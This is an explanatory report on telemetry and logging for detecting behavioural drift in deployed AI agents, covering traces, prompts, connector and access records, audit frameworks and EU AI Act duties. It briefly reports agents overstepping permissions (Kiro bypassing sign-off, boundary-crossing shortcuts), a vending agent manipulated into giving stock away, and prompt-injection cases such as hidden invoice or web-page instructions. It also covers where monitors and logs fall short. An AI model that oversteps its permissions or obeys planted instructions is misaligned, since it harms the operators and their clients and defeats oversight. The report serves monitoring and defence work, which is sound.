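# Machine Data and Telemetry for Detecting Behavioural Drift in Deployed AI Agents

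## AI agents, behavioural drift and the records agents leave

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to use as they see fit, an agent can search a database, send a message or move money without a person intervening. Institutions usually test an agent before deploying it, but its behaviour may change later if its model, its instructions or the systems it can reach change.

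*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons why testing AI systems before deployment is not enough. Most testing takes place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input. An institution that wants to know how its agent behaves now has to look at the records that computer systems write while the agent works.

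The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, present two company definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's focuses on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. A definition based on tool use is more useful for monitoring, because logs record tool calls directly, while independence has to be inferred.

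### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical AI agent works in an accounts-payable office, which pays an institution's suppliers. It reads invoices from a mailbox, searches a ledger for the matching order and can make payments. An outside company supplies its model. At the start of every run, the model receives a page of plain-English instructions to pay invoices that match an order and pass the rest to a clerk. The agent's memory holds notes on suppliers from earlier runs. Its tools let it read, search and pay, and each tool works through a connector, which is a software link to another system (here the mailbox, the ledger or the payment service). The agent also has entitlements, which are permissions to read or change specific resources.

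The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, has much the same inventory, and adds planning, the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and each other, human approvals, and logging. It also separates permission to read from permission to write. The accounts-payable agent can do limited harm with the ledger, which it can only search, but more with the payment service.

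An agent's operator is the institution that runs it. The operator sets the agent's instructions and permissions but may have little control over the model.

### Machine data and training data

Machine data consists of the records that systems produce automatically as they run. It becomes telemetry when an operator collects it from running systems and sends it to a central place for analysis. The accounts-payable agent leaves logs of the prompts it received and the outputs it produced, along with records of activity on each connector. The mail server and the ledger keep their own records of which identity accessed which resource and when, and another system records each change to the agent's entitlements. Engineers often link the records of a whole run into a trace, in which each step, such as a model call or a tool call, is a span.

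Training data is what a developer builds a model from, and it can matter a good deal in explaining how the model came to be. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams had to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. However, the exercise involved a fault that was in the model before deployment.

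Suppose an accounts-payable agent pays the same invoice twice. Its training data contains nothing about that invoice, the note in memory that misled the agent, or the permission that somebody widened the week before, because all of these came after training. Only machine data can show what the agent did, but it is less useful for showing why it did it. A payment record proves that the agent paid, but investigators have to look for the reason in the surrounding prompts and outputs, if the operator kept them.

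### Drift depends on the reference point

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in what an agent does, measured against a stated reference. Researchers choose different references, and an agent can drift relative to one but not another.

One option is to compare the agent with its own past. The operator draws up a baseline (a description of the agent's normal behaviour) from a period of ordinary work and compares later work with it. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guidance page for AWS cloud customers, recommends two to four weeks of measurements and regular updates after that, because comparison with a fixed baseline would eventually flag every day as abnormal. But regular updates will also make gradual drift part of the baseline, so an agent that grows slightly laxer each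 month may never look unusual compared with the month before.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures drift against policy instead. It defines an agent's boundary as $B = (D, T, S, H)$, where $D$ is the data the agent may read, $T$ the tools it may use, $S$ the scope of its task and $H$ how long it may keep acting. A run drifts if at least one action falls outside $B$ and no attacker prompted that action. The team tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting forbidden shortcut. The models that completed the most tasks crossed the boundary in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Because the team designed the tasks to tempt agents, these figures do not estimate how often agents cross the boundary in ordinary offices.

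The more useful result for monitoring is that the rates barely changed when the team repeated the runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model. An agent that oversteps in half its runs in both January and June has violated policy since its first day, but its behaviour has not changed. Strictly, drift means change over time, though researchers also use the word for a constant breach like this one. A baseline drawn from such an agent's first weeks would record the breach as normal.

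Conversely, an agent's behaviour can change without violating policy. A new version of the model might lead the accounts-payable agent to search the ledger three times per invoice instead of once. An unchanged agent can also begin to break the rules if the finance director lowers the limit on automatic payments and nobody edits the agent's instructions.

Drift can also be judged against an agent's approved purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) compares changes at run time with the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, use a similar reference, the agent's intended role or what its user currently wants, and found drift of this kind in 56 of 695 publicly reported incidents. Those incidents came from two databases, so the share is weak evidence of how common drift is. In one case, an Anthropic Claude agent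 ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into repeated concessions until it was setting prices to zero and giving stock away, and the business went broke. Setting prices is presumably part of a shopkeeper's job, so checking permissions alone might not have flagged any of the price cuts.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general problem that steps that are each within tolerance can add up to a large departure from the starting configuration. A monitor therefore needs both a baseline and a criterion for when the difference from it begins to matter.

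### What makes an agent drift

The causes correspond roughly to the agent's parts, plus the work that comes in and the people who might interfere with it.

| What changed | Example in the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| The model | The model's maker releases a new version, which is more willing to guess an unclear total |
| The instructions | An employee shortens the page and drops the sentence about matching orders |
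| Memory, or a long session | Notes pile up until the agent treats one supplier as beyond question |
| The workload | The institution buys a subsidiary whose invoices carry no order numbers |
| A connector or permission | The IT department connects the staff directory, and the agent starts to look up bank details there |
| Outside manipulation | An invoice contains hidden text that tells the agent to pay a different account |

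The evidence for these causes is uneven. Voroshilov (2026) tested the effect of instructions directly in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, which simulated a small Hong Kong asset management firm. The firm's agent had to email quarterly updates to eligible clients while a manager sent messages pressing it to reach more people. With the same six messages, model and data, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when its instructions omitted the eligibility rules and in 4 of 15 when one sentence stated them. (The abstract gives the second figure as 2 of 15, but the results section reports that number for a milder version with three messages.) The difference is large, but a simulation of one firm with 15 runs per condition cannot establish the size of the effect precisely.

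In the same simulation, Voroshilov also varied the workload, keeping the instructions and changing only the firm's client records. With one set of records, the agent loosened the rule on investor classification but kept the rule on marketing consent. With another, where loosening classification would have added few recipients, it dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs. Identical agents at two firms could therefore loosen or drop different rules.

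Wang and colleagues count 44 incidents in which permissions outlasted or exceeded their original purpose. In one, which required no change to the model, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

There is less evidence that accumulated memory causes drift. Rath argues that an agent's decisions can drift from its intended design over hundreds of interactions, even if the model's parameters do not change. But every figure in the paper comes from simulation, so it offers a hypothesis and terms for describing drift, but no measured rate.

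Outside manipulation only partly fits the definition of drift. A single hijacked run is an incident, but it becomes drift if the planted text stays in memory or the attacker keeps coming back. Manipulation can also exploit old permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes an invented but realistic case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every entry carries the identity of a trusted agent.

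### Drift and ordinary variation

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls the variation between repeated runs of identical prompts "baseline behavioural drift", and attributes it to random sampling and the infrastructure that serves the model. "Random variation" is a clearer name, because nothing lasting has happened. In some runs of Voroshilov's simulation, but not in otherwise identical ones, the agent put up to fifty clients' addresses in one visible field, so that each client could see the others.

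A single odd run is therefore weak evidence of drift. Suppose the accounts-payable agent normally refers 5 per cent of invoices to a clerk and handles 100 a day. If the invoices are independent of each other, chance alone would produce nine or more referrals on about one working day in sixteen. But nine a day over a month of 20 working days would total 180 referrals where the operator expected 100, which chance is very unlikely to explain. Drift shows in rates over many runs, so detecting it requires statistical tests.

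*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the onset of drift within a single run as the step after which the agent's actions no longer match any faithful way of doing the task. The definition allows for an agent that returns to proper-looking steps for a while and then departs again, so a few normal actions after a suspicious one are weak evidence that the agent has not drifted.

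### Data drift, concept drift and performance drift

Engineers who monitored earlier machine-learning systems used three terms for change, and AWS still asks its customers to distinguish between them. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as more invoices arriving as photographs. Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and correct output, as when a new tax rule makes last year's treatment of an invoice wrong. Performance drift is a decline in output quality, such as a rising share of wrong payments.

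All three suit a system that takes an input, returns an answer and stops. An agent takes a series of steps to reach its answer, and some of them can be wrong even when the answer is right. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed its task in 92 per cent of runs, as judged by another model, but crossed its authorization boundary in 57 per cent. A monitor that scored only the finished work would have found few problems. Microsoft, which sells monitoring products, says ordinary health metrics can miss similar failures. In its example, a research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the content to an email agent, which then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. The system registers no failures, errors or alerts.

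Measuring performance drift also requires knowing the right answer. A bank that scores loans eventually learns who repaid, but Rath points out that much of an agent's work has no such ground truth. Rao and colleagues found the same complaint among practitioners and in the research literature. The older terms also don't cover a change in what the system can do. When the accounts-payable agent gains access to the staff directory, its invoices and the correct way to handle them may stay the same, and its error rate may even fall.

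### Three open questions

An operator first has to know what to record. The options range from full prompts to bare access records. In practice, the logs are often scattered across systems that different teams own.

Another question is whether anyone can detect drift from those records early enough to act on it and without too many false alarms. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on in 2025 were still asking how to set baselines and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

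Institutions may not have the money, computing power and qualified staff that monitoring requires. The same participants described all three as obstacles. They also thought the field was making too little use of the telemetry it already collects.

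## The records an institution needs, and what each one shows

Suppose an administrator raises the accounts-payable agent's payment limit from £5,000 to £10,000 on a Monday evening. On Tuesday morning a clerk starts the agent's daily run, and the agent opens an invoice for £8,400 from a paper supplier. It finds the matching order in the ledger and tries to pay the bank account listed there, but the payment service rejects the transfer because that account has closed. The agent's memory holds a note from three weeks earlier that lists a different account for the supplier, and the agent sends the money to that account.

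A growing tendency to pay accounts that appear only in the agent's own notes would be drift, but a single payment like this is not. The operator can count such payments only if its records capture the rejected attempt, the note and the new limit, and no single record holds all three.

### Execution logs and traces

The agent's own software writes the execution log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such software typically runs. The software builds a list of messages, starting with the instructions, relevant memory and the request, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches its step limit.

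A trace breaks this loop into spans. The £8,400 payment would produce ten spans: one for the whole run, five for model calls, and four for tool calls (the mailbox read, the ledger search, the rejected payment and the successful one). Each span holds a start time, a duration, a link to its parent span and any error.

Traces are good for detecting changes in the steps an agent takes. If the agent stopped searching the ledger before paying, the search spans would disappear even though the payments still went through. But traces don't record what happens outside the software that writes them. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes an attack that researchers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring tools, reproduced. A malicious add-on for the coding agent Claude Code ran commands that sent a login token to the attacker while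 the software was still preparing the prompt. The model then read the add-on and refused to run it, so a log of the model's inputs and outputs would have shown the refusal but not the theft.

### OpenTelemetry's common format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for telemetry, so products from different companies can read the same records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the span for a model call. Only the operation and the provider are mandatory in every case. The other fields include the model requested, the model that responded, a conversation identifier, settings such as temperature, the number of input and output tokens (word fragments), and the reason the model stopped. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name, identifier and version.

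The two model fields are useful for detecting drift. In the specification's example, the software requests `gpt-4` and a model named `gpt-4-0613` responds. If the responding model's name changes while the requested name stays the same, the operator can tell when the supplier switched models. The fields don't show a switch if the supplier keeps the same name for the new version.

By default, these spans leave out prompts, outputs, system instructions and tool definitions. These are "Opt-In" fields, which somebody has to turn on. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and outputs are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A default trace of the £8,400 payment would therefore show five model calls and their token counts, but not the invoice or the note. If an employee deleted a sentence from the agent's instructions, the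 only sign might be a slight fall in input tokens, which a longer invoice would hide.

The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026) reported in May that they still had "Development" status, with no public date for a stable version, and that version 1.41 had changed how tool spans are named and split the agent-invocation span in two. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June, and that the repository had made no official release by 21 August. Renaming a field can create false drift, because a query for the old name finds nothing after the update and the agent appears to have stopped using a tool. To limit this, OpenTelemetry says existing software should keep emitting its old version of the conventions by default and offer a setting for the newest one. An operator comparing records from different months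 needs to know which version produced each month's records.

### Prompts and retrieved context

The context record holds the model's input: the instructions, the request, notes from memory, and any documents or tool results that the software added. The agent's software produces this record too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the identifier and rank of each retrieved document, its source, author and freshness, and a hash of the passage used. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes when the text changes. An operator can compare hashes to detect that a passage has changed, without keeping a copy of every version.

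For the £8,400 payment, the context record would show that the note was in the prompt and, if the software logs sources, that it came from an email three weeks earlier. Context records from many runs can also show changes in the agent's inputs. Zhang and colleagues list a refreshed search index, an altered configuration and gradual change in what users send among the causes of drift.

The context record cannot show which part of the prompt influenced the model. The note may also have been in the prompt for a dozen earlier invoices that the agent paid to the account listed in the ledger. Prompts are also the most sensitive of these records, and the law limits how long an institution may keep them.

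### Outputs and written reasoning

Outputs are everything the model returns, including its messages to people and its requests to use tools. They can show that an agent has begun to refuse more invoices or to guess at unclear totals. They do not prove that a requested action took place. On Tuesday, for example, the model requested two payments to the supplier, but only one went through.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and the software can log whatever part of it the model's supplier exposes. If the reasoning before the second payment read "ledger account closed, using account from supplier note", an investigator would know to look at the note first, and could search months of logged reasoning for other payments that relied on notes.

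The reasoning is weaker evidence of what caused the payment. The model generates it like any other text, and the log proves only that the model wrote it. The model might instead have written "amount matches order, proceed", which is true but leaves out the note. To test whether the note led to the payment, the operator could replay the invoice in a test system, several times each with and without the note, and compare where the agent tries to send the money. That requires the original prompt and the same versions of the model and tools, so the institution needs records of these even if it logs the reasoning in full.

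Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed a recording system that leaves out the model's raw reasoning and records the action it proposed instead. They argue that raw reasoning varies between suppliers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that suppliers' contracts may forbid logging it. The variation is a particular problem for drift detection, because a new model version may phrase its reasoning differently while taking the same actions. Still, an operator that discards reasoning it is allowed to keep loses useful clues.

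### Connector activity

A connector can log the traffic between an agent and another system, or the operator can route several connectors through a gateway and log their traffic there. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. The main fields in these logs are the tool called, the arguments sent, the result returned, the time taken and any decision to allow or block the call.

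This record would show if the accounts-payable agent started querying the staff directory, or fetching 5,000 ledger rows where it used to fetch five. It can also reveal changes in the system the connector links to. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking tool results for unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized text, any of which might carry planted instructions.

Connector logs are less useful when every call looks ordinary, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's case of the hijacked procurement agent. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario where a coding agent follows hidden instructions and leaks a developer's credentials through tool calls that look legitimate.

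### Access records

The system the agent accesses writes the access record. The payment service would log the credential the agent presented, the account paid, the amount, the time and the outcome.

The systems an agent accesses keep records independently of the agent's software, so those records survive if the software fails or somebody tampers with it. These records are the best place to see an agent accessing data for the first time. But they don't show what led to a request, and they may not identify who made it. Levine and colleagues point out that when an agent uses an engineer's token, the service's log does not show which of the two made the request.

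Access records also don't show drift in judgement. An agent that takes account numbers from its notes opens the same mailbox, searches the same ledger and calls the same payment service as one that takes them from the ledger. The account number differs, but somebody would notice only by comparing it with the ledger.

### Entitlement changes

Identity-management systems and administrators' consoles log changes to permissions. A useful entry records the agent, the old and new permissions, who made the change, who approved it and the time.

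An entitlement change can cause drift even when the model, the instructions and the memory stay the same. Before Monday, the agent would have passed an £8,400 invoice to a clerk, who might have noticed the closed account and telephoned the supplier. On Tuesday, the agent pays the invoice without that check.

The same entry can explain a change that would otherwise raise an alarm. A monitor that compared payments only with last month's behaviour would flag Tuesday's payment as the agent's first above £5,000, and would keep flagging others. By comparing the payments with the entitlement record, the operator can see that the larger ones began the morning after the limit rose, and can start a new baseline from that date.

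The raised limit explains the amount but not the new bank account, so an employee who dismissed the alarm because "the limit changed" would miss the note. The entry also doesn't prove that the change was right, since the administrator may have picked the wrong agent from a menu.

A permission leaves no entry if it was too broad from the start or if nobody withdraws it when it is no longer needed. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering and found the literature weak on revoking agents' capabilities and on day-to-day governance, but relatively mature on attacks and benchmarks.

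### Versions of the model, instructions and tools

A version record lists the agent's components at a given time. Release systems and configuration files hold most of this information. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach it to every action by storing hashes of the agent's program, the code that wraps each tool, and any add-on packages. With dated versions, an operator can check whether a change in behaviour coincided with a change in the agent.

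The list has to include the software packages each agent depends on, as well as its model. Levine and colleagues cite a March 2026 attack in which attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests between applications and model suppliers. An institution that had listed only its models could not have used the list to identify which agents depended on LiteLLM.

Version records show when a component changed, but not how the change will affect the agent's behaviour. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill (a written description of how to do a task) can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding context. Version records also don't capture drift that comes from memory or workload, which have no version number in most systems, or changes a supplier makes to a model without renaming it.

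| Record | Who produces it | Main fields | Drift it can reveal | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log and trace | The agent's software | Steps, order, times, errors, token counts | The agent stops checking the ledger before it pays | Actions outside the software that writes the trace |
| Prompts and retrieved context | The agent's software | Instructions, request, notes, document sources and hashes | Notes pile up, or planted text appears | Which part of the prompt influenced the model |
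| Outputs and reasoning | The model, through the agent's software | Replies, tool requests, exposed reasoning | More refusals or more guesses | Whether an action succeeded, and its real cause |
| Connector activity | The connector or a gateway | Tool, arguments, result, allow or block decision | A new tool comes into use, or far more data flows | Calls that bypass the gateway, and misuse that looks ordinary |
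| Access record | The system reached | Credential, resource, action, time, outcome | The agent reaches data it never used before | Poorer judgement within the usual resources |
| Entitlement change | Identity-management system | Old and new permission, who changed and approved it | The agent gains power to act without a clerk | Permissions that were always too broad |
| Versions | Release and configuration systems | Model, instructions, tools, packages, dates | Behaviour shifts on the day of an update | Changes in memory or workload, and unannounced model changes |

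### Joining the records

The seven records are much more useful together, but joining them requires shared identifiers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why joining records is harder for agents than for ordinary software. The person who requested the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. For the £8,400 payment, they are the clerk, the agent, the payment connector and the payment service.

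The session identifier links all the records from one run. Without it, an operator who sees a payment for £8,400 can't directly tell which of perhaps a hundred invoices the agent read that day led to it. Matching them by amount and time can fail when two suppliers bill the same sum.

The agent identifier matters once an institution runs more than one agent. If a second agent handles expense claims through the same connector, the operator cannot tell which agent made a payment without the identifier, and a change in one agent will distort the baselines of both.

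If the record doesn't identify the user who delegated the task, nobody can establish on whose authority the agent acted. Surapani and colleagues connect this with a long-standing security problem called the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of someone who may not have that authority. If the clerk who started Tuesday's run may approve payments only up to £2,000, the payment was improper even though it was below the agent's own limit. A record that names only the agent can't show this.

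The credential links the agent's records to those of the systems it reached, because the payment service identifies callers by their credentials. If the trace does not record which credential the agent used, the operator can only infer that the payment in the trace is the one in the service's log. If the clerks share that credential, a person may have made the payment in the log.

The payment service receives the session identifier only if the connector sends it, perhaps in a reference field. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* advises customers to log the requester's identity, run identifiers, and the arguments, permissions and outputs of each tool call, and to represent their traces in OpenTelemetry's format. However, the required and recommended fields for OpenTelemetry's agent-invocation span do not include the delegating user, the credential or the permission.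 Operators that follow both recommendations will probably have to add these fields themselves, and each will choose its own names for them.

### What research systems record

The gap around permissions also appears in research. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 on how to record, organise and analyse agents' logs. They compared logging approaches by ten criteria:

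- **Where the approach logs:** the whole run, individual calls to models or tools, and communication between agents or components.
- **What it logs:** the identity and state of the agents involved, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, exposed reasoning, and permissions.
- **How it logs:** from within the agent's software, or by intercepting traffic at a boundary such as a gateway.

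The survey lists three of the sixteen studies in this comparison as recording permission information. One links authorization details to actions across agents and outside tools, and another adds access-related attributes to telemetry. The third keeps execution paths and agent identities so that a policy engine can evaluate each action. It is a borderline case because identities alone do not count under the survey's rule. According to the survey, few studies record permissions because someone has to deliberately attach the relevant one to each action, whereas inputs, outputs and timings can be read from a running system. These are research prototypes, so the count does not measure what institutions do.

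Exposed reasoning is about as rare; the survey names two approaches. Other researchers try to reconstruct reasoning that nobody logged. Watson, one system in the survey, uses a language model to infer candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The result may help with debugging, but it is one model's guess about another, and it is even further from the cause of the agent's behaviour than the reasoning the agent writes itself.

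The survey also warns that the same term can mean different things in logs from different systems, even after the logs are put into a common structure. The agent's software might mark a payment "successful" when the service accepts the request, while the service marks it "successful" only once the money has arrived. The two logs would then give different counts of successful payments even if nothing had gone wrong.

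### Testing the payment against five conditions

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, offer a way to judge whether a set of records is good enough. They start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach about an action:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ whether it complied with a stated policy, $r$ who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ the record's protection against alteration. Each element requires one condition, and the paper gives ways to measure each. Suppose the accounts-payable office keeps OpenTelemetry traces with content capture turned off, the access records, and the log of entitlement changes.

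*Action recoverability* is how well the record shows what happened. It has two measures: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the share of required fields preserved for each action. All four tool calls appear in the trace. If an auditor needs the tool, time, arguments and result of each call, all four fields are available for the two payment attempts, because the payment service logged what the trace left out. Only two might be available for the ledger search, since the trace shows that the agent searched but not what it searched for or found.

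*Lifecycle coverage* concerns which phases of a run the log records, including retries, approvals and handovers. The log needs to include the rejected attempt. If it kept only successful actions, the agent would seem to have ignored the ledger's bank account for no reason, when it had tried that account first. Nian and colleagues add that a missing phase is ambiguous. A record with no approval could mean that nobody approved the payment or that the approval wasn't logged.

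*Policy checkability* is whether the record is enough to decide if a rule was followed. In the paper, the result can be comply, violate or undecidable. Suppose the office limits payments to £10,000 and requires a clerk to confirm any new bank details. The payment complied with the limit, but the second rule is undecidable if the records have no field for a clerk's confirmation. The paper proves that any rule that depends on a field that no relevant step records stays undecidable, however many events the operator logs. So an office that wants to know whether its agent is drifting away from a rule must check, before the drift begins, that its records contain the fields the rule depends on.

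*Responsibility attribution* requires records that show the whole chain from the clerk through the agent and the connector to the payment service. The payment does not meet this condition if the records omit the delegating user or if clerks share the agent's credential.

*Evidence integrity* has four levels. At level 0, which includes a trace in an ordinary database table, anyone with access can change the record unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 links entries by hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can check.

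The office can therefore say what its agent paid and that the sum was within the limit, but not whether anyone confirmed the new account. A few extra fields would fix this. The framework is a proposal rather than a tested standard, and it leaves each institution to set its own pass marks. The evidence that ordinary agents fall short is also indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64 per cent of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues treat basic security as necessary for trustworthy records, but acknowledge that the scan did not measure auditability.

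### Records from inside and outside the agent

Most of the logging approaches that Wang and colleagues surveyed run inside the agent's software. This gives them access to the prompt, the plan and the step that each tool call belongs to, but they depend on that software to report accurately and completely.

Fewer approaches monitor the agent from outside. One of them, AgentSight, uses probes in the operating system to observe the agent's encrypted model traffic and its effects on the computer, without changing the agent. Outside monitoring can catch actions that the agent's software never logged, but it has to match each action to the right run and request. According to the survey, only two approaches capture data from both inside and outside the agent.

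A gateway sits between the two, since it receives each call in full and can stop it. Nian and colleagues tested one such system, Aegis, which checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, against 1 to 30 seconds for a typical model response, so delay is not a serious objection. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test set, but the set was too small and selectively chosen to show how well it would block new ones. It also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 400 tool calls a day would have about five wrongly held up.

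A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. Levine and colleagues report that when Datadog looked for AI applications within the company, it found some that contacted model suppliers directly and would have been missing from an inventory built from gateway logs. Datadog sells the product that found these applications, but the point is hard to dispute. For the accounts-payable agent, the payment service's own log is the safest record of what was paid, because every payment has to pass through that service, whichever route the request took.

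### Missing and altered records

Records that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the Agent Flight Recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it. An operator can test for gaps by comparing two independent records. If the payment service lists 97 payments for the agent's credential and the traces contain 95, two payments have no trace. The logging may have failed, or another program or a clerk may have used the credential. The operator needs to investigate each possibility, and the traces alone would not reveal any of them.

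Some lost information can be recovered. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that anyone with the key can later identify which agent wrote which passage. In systems of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it still attributed 22 to 24 per cent correctly, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. The method recovers only authorship, so it cannot restore a missing approval or show whether a payment broke a rule.

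Protection against alteration usually relies on a hash chain, in which each entry stores the hash of the one before:

$$p_i = H(e_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the value stored in entry $i$, $e_{i-1}$ is the previous entry and $H$ is the hash function. If somebody edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 6. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later link, so an outsider needs a copy of some later hash to detect the change. The Agent Flight Recorder groups entries into batches and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain.

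In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. Its structured fields also made the records easier to search. A query for guardrail decisions returned only relevant events, whereas only about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant. More precise searches may help an ordinary office more than the cryptography does, because detecting drift depends on repeatedly counting the same kind of event.

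Few institutions need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten is enough for internal audit, and that public anchoring makes sense when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party to trust. Even the full system cannot guarantee that entries are true if they were written after an attacker took over the computer that runs the agent, because the chain links false entries in the same way as true ones.

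## Legal duties to keep agent records, and limits on keeping them

Accounting rules usually require an institution to keep its payment records, even when an agent made the payments, but they don't require it to keep the prompt behind a payment or the note in an agent's memory. The EU's AI Act requires logs of what an AI system does, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that shortlists job applicants would normally fall under Annex III, while one that pays invoices probably falls under neither annex.

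### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An institution that builds and uses its own hiring agent is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Lifetime of the system |
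| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance, under a written plan | Lifetime of the system |

According to the European Commission's official copy of *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and any "substantial modification" of the system, support the provider's monitoring under Article 72, and support the deployer's own monitoring. Substantial modification is the Act's closest equivalent to drift and broadly means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

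*Article 19*, reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 26* both set the six-month minimum, which other laws can change, particularly those on data protection. Both duties cover only the logs that a company or institution controls. This is a limit for agents because the deployer may hold the connector logs while the model's supplier holds the only reliable record of which version responded. Article 25 could help because it requires a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A provider could use that agreement to secure notice of model updates. The article exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models.

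### When the duties begin

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them with an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

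Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the amendment did not change its formal start date. But Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the article probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave providers of Annex III systems only three months to use them.

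For a hiring agent put into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the model might count as a significant change, but a memory that slowly fills with misleading notes probably would not, since nobody has redesigned the agent. An older agent could therefore drift a long way without triggering the duty to log it.

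The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep all the data needed to assess compliance if the company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Such an order could extend retention in individual cases. Exceptions include certain systems from financial institutions.

### What a compliant log can leave out

The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a railway station. The fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These are of limited use for detecting drift, because a drop in matches could mean either that the system had begun to miss faces or that fewer people passed the cameras that week. To tell which, an investigator would want the searches that found no match and the version of the model,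 neither of which is on the list.

Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The guide treats drift detection as one way to do post-market monitoring, but Article 12 doesn't mention drift or name any fields for it.

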